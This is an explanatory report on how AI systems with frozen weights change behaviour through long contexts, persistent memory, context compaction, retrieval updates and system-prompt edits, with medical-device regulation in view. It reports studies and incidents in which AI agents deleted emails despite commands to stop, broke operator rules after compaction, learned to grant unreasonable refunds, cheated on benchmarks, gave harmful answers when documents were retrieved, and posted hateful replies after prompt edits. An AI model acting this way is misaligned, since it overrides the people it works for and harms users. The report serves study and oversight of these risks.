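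In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked such shifts inside three open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it answered as its usual assistant self, then subtracted its average activity while it played other characters. The difference gave them a scale of how assistant-like the model was at any moment. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings moved them away from that end. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the models' activity within its normal range on this scale reduced harmful answers.

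The finding about coding may not hold for very long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on coding sessions of up to thousands of steps and found that some drifted from their usual manner almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a shorter version, didn't reliably reverse the drift.

### Adaptation, or just a different input?

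In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) call AI an adaptive technology, partly because users can substantially change a language model's behavior without updating its parameters, for example through in-context learning. The argument against the locked-versus-adaptive distinction is roughly that locking is supposed to keep a device behaving as it did when tested, but examples and conversation can change how a model handles later questions, even on other subjects. A rule based only on weight changes will therefore classify a system as locked even though its behavior adapts in use.

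Descriptions of the rules tend to focus on weights. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical-device regulator doesn't currently allow adaptive learning in use, which the article describes as continued changes to a model's parameters. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* uses a broader definition that covers any change in behavior after deployment, but the mechanisms it lists are ongoing learning, recalibration and scheduled updates. Babu and colleagues come closer to the argument when they write that the distinction doesn't properly represent systems that adapt through external knowledge.

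The main objection to calling this learning is that context is input. A locked classifier gives different results for different scans, and nobody calls that adaptation. Likewise, when the clerk adds four examples, only C changes, and P_θ(Y | C) remains the same function. Wies and colleagues assume this in their theory, where training produces a function that stays constant while examples are added to its input. When the session ends, the context disappears and the next user starts from the same point as the last.

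The objection is correct about the model. Dherin's ΔW is consistent with it, since ΔW exists only in the mathematical analysis and differs from query to query. The FDA's "defined learning process" ends when a new version goes into service, but in-context learning alone produces no new version.

The objection is weaker as an account of the system, because it depends on counting the whole context as the input. If a nurse gets different answers to the same question at the start and end of a long conversation, the nurse has asked only one question, even though the model received two inputs. The comparison with scans also fails, because one scan doesn't affect how the classifier reads the next, whereas some of the text in a language model's context can act as a rule for handling the rest, as the reckless advice did in Liu's experiments. Tests on short, fresh prompts may reveal little about answers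 late in a session, even though the function is the same. Testers can address this by including contexts like those the product will build up in use, whether or not they call the change adaptation.

If the effect ends with the session, starting a fresh context for each item should prevent it, and Temkit recommends doing so. But sessions can be very long. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Short sessions aren't necessarily safe either, since five earlier verdicts were enough to produce Temkit's effect. A new session also ends the effect only if the software clears the context. Examples that an operator puts in the system prompt influence the model again in every session, and a product with persistent memory can carry text from one session into the next.

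## How does persistent memory make a frozen system change with use?

A frozen system with persistent memory changes with use because the software saves text in one session and puts it into the context of later ones. The weights stay the same, but the saved text affects how the system behaves, so it can get better or worse at its work over time.

### From one session to the next

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe the memory cycle with a formula. Write M_t for the memory before session t and H_t for the dialogue in that session. Then

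M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t)

where U is the procedure that writes to memory. The answers in a session depend on M_t, and M_t depends on all the sessions before it.

The cycle begins when the system writes to memory. When a nurse finishes a session with the hospital's assistant, for example, the software may save the whole transcript, or a model may extract a few facts or a lesson from it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe Spark, a memory product their own company makes. In their experiments, the agent writes only after a task has ended and it has received feedback, so that a confident mistake made mid-conversation doesn't go straight into memory. It then writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

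The store also needs upkeep because it grows. Software merges duplicates, reconciles conflicting notes and deletes old ones, or a model rewrites the whole memory into a shorter text. Spark does this without human review.

In the next session, the software either puts the whole memory into the context or searches it for notes that resemble the request and adds those. A note that the search misses stays in the store but has no effect in that session. The context also contains the system prompt and the question.

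Some memories are facts and preferences, such as "works on the cardiac ward" or "likes short answers". Others record what the agent did in past cases and how it turned out, or give general rules drawn from those cases. A memory can also be a skill, which is a reusable procedure for a type of task and may include code that the agent runs.

### Improvement without training

*Memento-Skills* stores skills as folders of instructions, prompts and code. For each task, a search component picks a skill, the frozen model applies it, and a judge checks the answer. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. If the rewritten skill fails an automatic test, the system restores the old version. If a skill fails too often, the system creates a new one.

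The system learned from 100 questions in GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks such as web research, and 788 in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. It was then tested on other questions from the same benchmarks. The baseline could also read and write memory, but couldn't rewrite skills or add new ones in response to failures. The full system scored 66.0% on GAIA against 52.3% for the baseline, and 38.7% on Humanity's Last Exam against 17.9%. Its library grew from 5 skills to 41 on GAIA and 235 on Humanity's Last Exam.

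The GAIA result is the weaker of the two. The gain comes to about nine of 65 test questions, and most of the skills refined in training never came into use in the test, so it is unclear how much they contributed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a skill refined on one biology question often helped with others. All the experiments used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, so they don't show whether the skills would help a different one. (The language model was frozen, but the team had trained the small model that picks the skills.)

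Tablan and colleagues tested an agent with and without memory on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent attempted each task four times, always in a fresh conversation. Every version could search about 700 policy documents. One version with memory was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

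| Model | No memory | Learned from verdicts | Learned from corrections | Read the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

On the first attempt, when the memory was empty, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the version with corrections and 6 in the version without memory, a difference that chance could explain. By the fourth attempt, it was solving 23 in the version with corrections. Only the stored notes carried over from one attempt to the next.

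The gains were not always stable. After Mistral had solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had learned from verdicts alone. Claude with corrections did so 83% of the time. Mistral also failed all four attempts at 3 of the 13 tasks it had sometimes solved without memory, though this could be random variation.

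Each correction contained the solution to a task the agent then faced again, so these results are about recurring problems. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than look up answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. But they didn't test unfamiliar types of task, and they ran each condition only once.

For the last column of the table, each model read the memory that the other had built from corrections, without adding to it. Both did better than with no memory. Mistral also did better than on its own fourth attempt, probably because Claude had solved 49 of the tasks that Mistral never solved without memory. But Tablan and colleagues cite *MemCollab*, which found that one model's memory can make another perform worse than it would with no memory, because the notes carry over the first model's habits.

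### A preference that spreads to unrelated work

Suppose a user mentions that they like to skim novels. The memory software saves "prefers quick reviews" and drops the part about novels. Later, at work, the user asks the agent to merge a large batch of products into a live catalog. The merging tool offers a "quick" or "comprehensive" check of the data. The memory search retrieves the note because its wording resembles the request, and the agent chooses "quick". Errors then reach the live catalog, although the user never asked for a less careful check.

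This example is adapted from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, in which Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect across 105 invented scenarios. The scenarios covered five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven fields, such as healthcare and finance. Each had a work request, a tool, and five or six memories from the user's private life that expressed the trait. A set of neutral memories matched these in length and style.

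They gave eight models each request with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones, five times each. A rule-based program then calculated the share of important tool settings that had moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. With biased memories, the average share was between 38% and 83%, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. These are shares of settings rather than tool calls, so a call in which two of four important settings got worse would count as 50%.

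A model revised the scenarios in up to four attempts to produce the largest possible effect on GPT-5.2, and the researchers then checked that the memories were realistic and irrelevant to the task. The results therefore show how strongly memories can influence a model, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no key words matched, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

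In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the biased memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. Reversing the shift restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model thus seems to treat a remark about private life much like a standing instruction.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. A filter removed every biased memory from these scenarios, but they were easy cases because work and private life never overlapped. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories.

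### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Past cases can cause harm even when each one records a success. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in an unintended direction. They had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had used. Then they asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both conditions. Part of the drop in refusals could come from the longer prompt rather than the content of the strategies, because the comparison doesn't separate the two.

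In another test, a customer-service agent went through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behavior on ten test questions was stable at first but suddenly got worse at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have missed the problem. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past cases by hand and tested seven models on them. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time. They never did so without the memories. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Adding a note that the memories were only for reference reduced the average to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%.

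### What gets lost in a summary

To write a summary, the software has to leave things out before anyone knows what later tasks will need. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but wait for her approval. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop, and she had to shut it down at the computer running it.

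Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation 100 times with an open-weight model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message to continue, which didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions only to 13, perhaps because some summaries had already redescribed the task as deleting emails.

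In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule against a certain action. No model broke a rule while it was in the context, but models broke rules in 30% of runs after the software compacted the context into a summary. In a closer check of 81 runs, models never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it survived the summary, but did in 40% of the other 63. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms that models follow from training. Compaction didn't affect rules in the system prompt, because the software left that part intact.

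The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator could change an agent's behavior by switching to a cheaper summarizer.

How often instructions disappear depends heavily on the setting. Across Wang's tests with inserted instructions, compaction preserved only 17% of them on average. But some of the methods were crude and kept almost nothing, and some of the histories joined many unrelated conversations together, so an early instruction might reasonably look out of date. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' requirements. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of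 those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Ordinary performance tests may not reveal these losses. When Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction started, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, because the agents could reread their own files. But on one of the benchmarks, the first summary left out an average of about one of the task's three rules against cheating across three models, and the tenth left out about two. The missing rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first compaction. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found a similar decline when they put 20 project decisions into a long conversation. Of these decisions, 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three.

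Keeping rules separate from the summary helps a great deal. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of instructions this way. In Chen's study, violations fell to zero when the software reinserted the rules after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens.

### Aging over fifty sessions

A system that never deletes anything can still give worse answers as its memory grows. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to measure this over simulated deployments of 50 sessions. The table gives results for four of their ten memory systems, all using the model GPT-6 Luna. Scores range from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss).

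| Memory system | Facts gone from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every passage and searches them | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Model manages its own notes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Model repeatedly consolidates the memory | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| SimpleMem (extracts items and searches them) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The store that keeps everything loses accuracy because the search returns similar entries instead of the right one. The consolidated memory keeps up with changes but loses facts that never changed. SimpleMem does fairly well in every column, so severe aging isn't inevitable. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers asked for facts directly. Accuracy fell when they requested something that depended on a stored fact, such as an email to "my gym".

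Wrong answers were hard to spot because the model usually gave another stored value and rarely responded that it didn't know. The prompt called for only a value, which discouraged that response. In Zahn and Chana's test, by contrast, a model that had lost facts to compaction said so every time.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the memory at session 30. This made almost no difference to systems that search stored items, but systems in which a model rewrites the memory could lose many more facts. In the worst case, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points. A stronger model may discard more when it rewrites the memory, so it isn't necessarily a safer replacement.

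### Why this fails the "does not change with use" condition

A system that writes to its memory during use fails the FDA's 2019 condition for the same reason as one that keeps a running tally of past patients. Mistral's rise from 9 solved tasks to 23 and the refund agent's sudden decline both break the condition, because it applies whether a change is good or bad. The systems also fail the weaker requirement that the probabilities of different answers stay constant over time.

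The objection that context is only input is weaker for persistent memory than for a single conversation, because the user at the bank or the hospital didn't submit the stored notes. The system produced them from earlier use, which the condition rules out. Saving a note also combines the learning and updating stages of the FDA's adaptive algorithm, so no one has a chance to evaluate the result between them.

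A system with a memory can still meet the condition, as long as using the system can't change the memory. When Tablan's two models read each other's memory stores, writing was turned off, so every task began with the same notes.

### One product, many versions

Many products keep a separate memory for each user. The behavior of the system then depends on the user u as well as the time t:

F_{u,t}(x) = f(x; weights, configuration_t, M_{u,t}, …)

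A regulator may have approved one product, but after a few months each user has a slightly different one. The tool-drift experiments can be read as comparing such users, since the model, the tool and the request were identical and only the memories differed. If the hospital's assistant has stored "likes short answers" for one nurse, it could leave out a warning about kidney function that it gives to the nurse at the next desk.

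Tests on a new account don't cover the effects of accumulated memory, and averages can hide them. Suppose 950 nurses get a correct answer 99% of the time, while 50 nurses with unhelpful memories get one only 60% of the time. A test with an empty memory gives 99%, and the average over all the nurses is still 97%. The hospital would have to compare users to find the problem. To reproduce a particular error, it would need that nurse's memory as it was when the error occurred.

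A shared memory, which Spark also supports, would keep the nurses on the same version, but it would also spread mistakes further. If the refund agent had shared its memory with a company's other agents, a single high rating could have changed how all of them treated customers.

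## How does updating the retrieved documents change the answers?

A document collection is like a shared memory written by people rather than by the system. Updating it can change the answers for every user at once, which is often the purpose, as when the hospital's pharmacy uploaded a revised guideline. But an update can also change answers that nobody meant to change, because the model receives only a few passages for each question and a new passage can replace an old one.

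### How the software picks passages

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides it into a preparation phase and an answering phase.

In the preparation phase, the software splits every document into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answers, turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores the vectors in the retrieval index.

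When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The software then compares q with the vector d of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The software ranks the passages by similarity and puts the top k into the context, where k is a setting. (Some systems rank passages by the words they share with the question instead. Many products also search their own saved memories in one of these ways.)

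### How adding a document can remove a warning

Suppose the hospital's assistant uses k = 3, and a nurse asks how long before an operation a patient should stop taking a blood thinner. That morning, a colleague uploaded a leaflet about the drug for day-surgery patients.

| Passage | Similarity | Rank before the upload | Rank after the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interval for stopping the drug | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
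| New leaflet for day-surgery patients | 0.80 | – | 2 |
| When to restart the drug | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Warning to stop earlier if the kidneys work poorly | 0.77 | 3 | 4 (left out) |

Before the upload, the assistant gives the interval and the kidney warning. Afterwards, it probably gives only the interval, even though the warning is still in the collection, unchanged, with the same similarity of 0.77. The leaflet may also be entirely correct. Raising k to 4 would bring the warning back, but only until another upload displaced it.

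Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured this kind of displacement. They ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for each, added about 1,980 documents and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original results remained in the top 50, in the same order relative to each other. For one type of index, the share that remained ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the query.

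The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took about a fifth of the places, as expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. At that rate, a system with k = 3 would lose at least one of its three passages on about half of all questions (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Many of those losses would be harmless, since the new passage may be just as useful. Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted documents but didn't test the answers.

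They also found that repeated searches of an unchanged index returned identical lists of passages when they fixed the random seeds. So retrieval doesn't have to add much noise, and if the same question returns a different list, someone has usually changed the collection or the search.

### Which changes an operator would notice

| Change | Effect on retrieval | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
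| Someone adds a document | Its passages can displace others on any related question | The upload, but not the displaced passages |
| Someone withdraws a document | Less relevant passages move up | The withdrawal, but not which answers relied on the document |
| Someone corrects a document | The model receives the new text, and the passage's rank can change too | The corrected fact, but probably not changes to other answers |
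| Engineers split the passages differently | A rule and its exception can end up in separate passages | The engineers know, but the clinical staff probably don't |
| Engineers replace the embedding model or the ranking rule, or change k | The selection can change for every question at once | As above, and possibly nothing if a vendor runs the search |
| Live web search replaces the fixed collection | Pages and search rankings change all the time | The switch, but not the later changes |

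The technical changes can alter answers even when every document stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 questions from each of five sets, four about financial reports and one about invented people and events. They used only questions that their system consistently answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. They counted a fault if the answer changed while the necessary evidence was still there, or if the answer stayed the same after the evidence had changed.

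Splitting the documents from a different starting point caused faults in 7.3% to 11.0% of tests, depending on the question set. Cutting the passages in half caused faults in 5.0% to 14.7%, and switching to a larger embedding model caused them in 0% to 13.6%. Even giving the model more evidence, by retrieving three passages instead of one, caused faults in 2.1% to 9.3%. The system normally retrieved only one passage, which probably made it more sensitive to how the documents were split than a product that retrieves several.

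The choice of embedding model can greatly affect which documents are retrieved. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran the same queries with three embedding models, the top 50 documents from any two models overlapped by only 43% to 54%.

Common automatic quality scores may not reveal these faults, because they rate an answer and its passages at a single moment. Kim and colleagues compared four such scores with their method, which checks the answers before and after a change. On a scale where 1 means finding every fault without false alarms, the best of the four scores reached 0.57, while their method reached at least 0.93. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI for liver disease, recommends evaluating how these tools perform after guideline updates before clinicians use them for live decisions.

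### Safe models that give unsafe answers

Retrieved documents can also affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and to 9.2% with them. The documents markedly changed the behavior of eight of the eleven models, mostly making them less safe, but hardly affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

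Harmful text in the paragraphs explains only a small part of this. Two automatic judges found harmful answers in 5.3% of the retrieved sets. When the paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% without documents. In one case, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their own training. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarizing sources. Their prompts with documents also used a different instruction from those without, which may account for some of the increase.

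*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the kinds of document more carefully. It tested five small open-weight models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, a document that contained the answer, related documents that didn't, or random harmless documents. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time without documents, 41.3% with the answer in a document, 4.3% with related documents and 0.3% with random ones. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. Related documents without the answer clearly made only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, less safe.

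The effect of harmless documents therefore seems to depend on the model, while documents with dangerous details have a much more consistent effect. Both studies compared answers with and without documents, rather than answers from successive versions of a collection. Still, their results suggest that a single upload could change how a system handles requests on the same subject, and that a safety test of the model alone wouldn't show this.

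An attacker can also change the answers by planting a document, either in the collection or on a website that a live search might return. Most earlier research on retrieval safety was about this threat, according to An and colleagues, but the increases they measured didn't require an attacker.

### Why freezing the collection can also cause harm

A hospital could avoid most of these effects by never changing its collection or its search. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), for example, describes a system that answers from a copy of UK clinical guidelines downloaded on July 16, 2025. A fixed copy makes tests repeatable but omits later revisions.

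Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, measured how a guideline revision can affect clinical advice. The World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B in March 2024. A few days later, the researchers asked GPT-4 about five invented patients whose recommended care differed between the two versions. One was a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per milliliter of blood. The new guideline had lowered the threshold for recommending treatment from 20,000 units to 2,000.

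Seven physicians rated the answers. On average, they judged that 51% agreed with the 2024 guideline when GPT-4 had no document, and 91% when the researchers attached the guideline. Without it, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 version. The study is small, and the researchers attached the whole guideline instead of having a system search it for passages. GPT-4 also gave its second answer in the same chat as the first, so the first was still in its context. But the model was the same in both conditions, and for a patient like the 36-year-old, the change affects whether GPT-4 recommends treatment.

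In that study, the outdated advice came from GPT-4's training. An outdated document can do more damage, because it can override an answer the model would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies where official guidance had changed. When one document with the old guidance was added to questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong.

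The instructions around the document had a large effect. When the prompt only presented the old document, a Qwen model abandoned 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model 30%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, these figures rose to 75% and 66%. The hospital's instruction to "answer only from approved guidelines" is similar, and should help while the guidelines are current, since models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. But it could make an outdated collection more harmful. These rates apply only to questions where the guidance has changed, which may be a small share of what nurses ask.

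Uploading the new guideline and leaving the old one in place doesn't fully solve the problem, because a similarity search can return either. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five models answer questions about medicines from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Answers were less accurate when very similar abstracts contradicted each other.

Putting a date on each document doesn't help much. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a question set before or after the guidance changed, and the date alone had little effect on the answers. Once the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

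Cancer specialists face this problem constantly, because the American Society of Clinical Oncology now issues "living guidelines" that can change at any time. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that marks updated guidelines and adds a note when the retrieved passages document a change. The test questions mentioned an outdated standard alongside the current one. When the assistant used Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.3% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 43.5% to 50.9% for ordinary retrieval and 56.5% for the model without any documents. With DeepSeek-R1, however, ordinary keyword search did better than the new assistant, at 62.0% against 50.9%.

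The simplest remedy is to delete the old guideline when the new one arrives. *ARCagent* (2026) argues instead for keeping every version and recording which sources disagree and about what. It deals with chronic fatigue syndrome, for which official guidelines contradict each other. For a hospital with one approved guideline per drug, deletion is probably safer. But if a nurse then asks why the interval has changed from two days to three, the assistant may have no document that explains the change.

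## How much can an edit to a prompt or a setting change?

An edit to a prompt or a setting can change almost nothing or most of what users see, and its length doesn't reliably predict how much. A new sentence in the system prompt goes into the context of every request, while a new document affects an answer only if the search retrieves it.

### What an operator can edit without training

| What the operator edits | How it acts on the answer | Example in the hospital assistant |
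|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Changes the text in front of every question | Without the sentence about referrals, the assistant guesses |
| Worked examples | Give the model a pattern to continue | Very short examples lead to short answers without caveats |
| Output format | Restricts what the model can write, and in what order | "Give only the number of days" leaves no room for a kidney warning |
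| Sampling settings | Change the odds of each token | A higher temperature makes rare answers more common |
| Reasoning effort | Controls how much working the model writes before it answers | At low effort, the model may overlook a second drug |
| Filter | Blocks or replaces a finished answer | A stricter filter withholds correct doses |
| Decision threshold | Turns a score into an action | The software alerts a doctor at a risk score of 0.7 instead of 0.8 |

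Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so a format that puts the verdict first makes the model give its verdict before it has written any reasons. The reasoning effort setting also matters because the answer can draw on any working the model writes first.

Filters and thresholds don't change the model's own output, but a threshold can magnify a small shift in it. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model rated 1,000 work tasks on a scale of exposure to automation. The researchers then reworded the system prompt in three ways, keeping every rule and numeric limit the same. Between 96% and 98% of the ratings stayed within one step of the original. But when they reduced the scale to "exposed" or "not exposed", only 84% to 89% of the labels matched, because a one-step shift can change a borderline task's label.

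### Grok in May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, people who asked it about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's new name got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, this went on for several hours, and someone later deleted many of the replies.

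xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit told Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". As Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, xAI reversed the edit and admitted that its author had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, block unreviewed edits and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

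It is less certain who made the change and what it said. CNN reported that xAI blamed a "rogue employee", but the phrase comes from one of Grok's replies, not the company's statement. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggested that Musk might have been involved but conceded that there was no proof. The instruction supposedly told the model to treat the genocide claim as real and to bring it up even in answers to unrelated questions. That wording also came from Grok. It fits what users saw, but a chatbot can invent a plausible account of its own prompt, as Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* pointed out.

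An earlier edit had also gone unreviewed. In February, an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI cofounder told users that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025), and xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the software around the model went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before and accidentally added outdated instructions to the model's input. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

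To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the behavior changed. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. It deleted the instructions, reworked the surrounding software, tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong and promised to publish the new prompt.

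None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the two about tone and engagement are ordinary advice for a social media account. They did the most damage in threads that already contained extremist posts, so a test on friendly threads might well have found nothing wrong.

Outside observers mostly blamed a different edit. On July 6, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behavior to this line, which xAI removed on July 8. But it isn't among the three lines that xAI identified. Willison also noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's line about offending people doesn't appear in the history of its published prompts. So the published prompts, which xAI began releasing after the May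 incident, were not a complete record of what the model received.

Neither edit fully explains Grok's behavior. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, Grok had already repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood before the July 6 change appeared. Unpublished edits could be responsible, or the model may have been prone to such replies without any edit.

xAI insisted that the model was not at fault. In a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, its head of legal affairs wrote that the incident involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". Musk had seemed to disagree in July. In a post quoted by News From The States, he complained that hours of work on the system prompt had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

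Both statements can be true. The letter is about whether anyone had changed the weights, and Musk's complaint is about what training had already put into them. A prompt makes some of the model's possible answers more likely and others less likely, so the weights must already have allowed the July replies. The unchanged weights are good evidence that an edit triggered the behavior, but they don't show that the model was sound.

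The New York Times tested xAI's published prompts more systematically, putting 41 political questions to Grok with system prompts from different times, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, the edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). Editing the prompt changed Grok's answers, but xAI couldn't control the direction on every subject.

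### Claude Code in spring 2026

The Grok edits were obvious within hours. Changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caused a subtler decline that took weeks to explain. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced users' complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the product less intelligent |
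| Older reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the clearing on every turn, so the agent lost track of its reasons |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | One coding evaluation fell by 3% |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights were not affected. Developers who called the model directly, without Claude Code or Anthropic's related agent products, saw no change.

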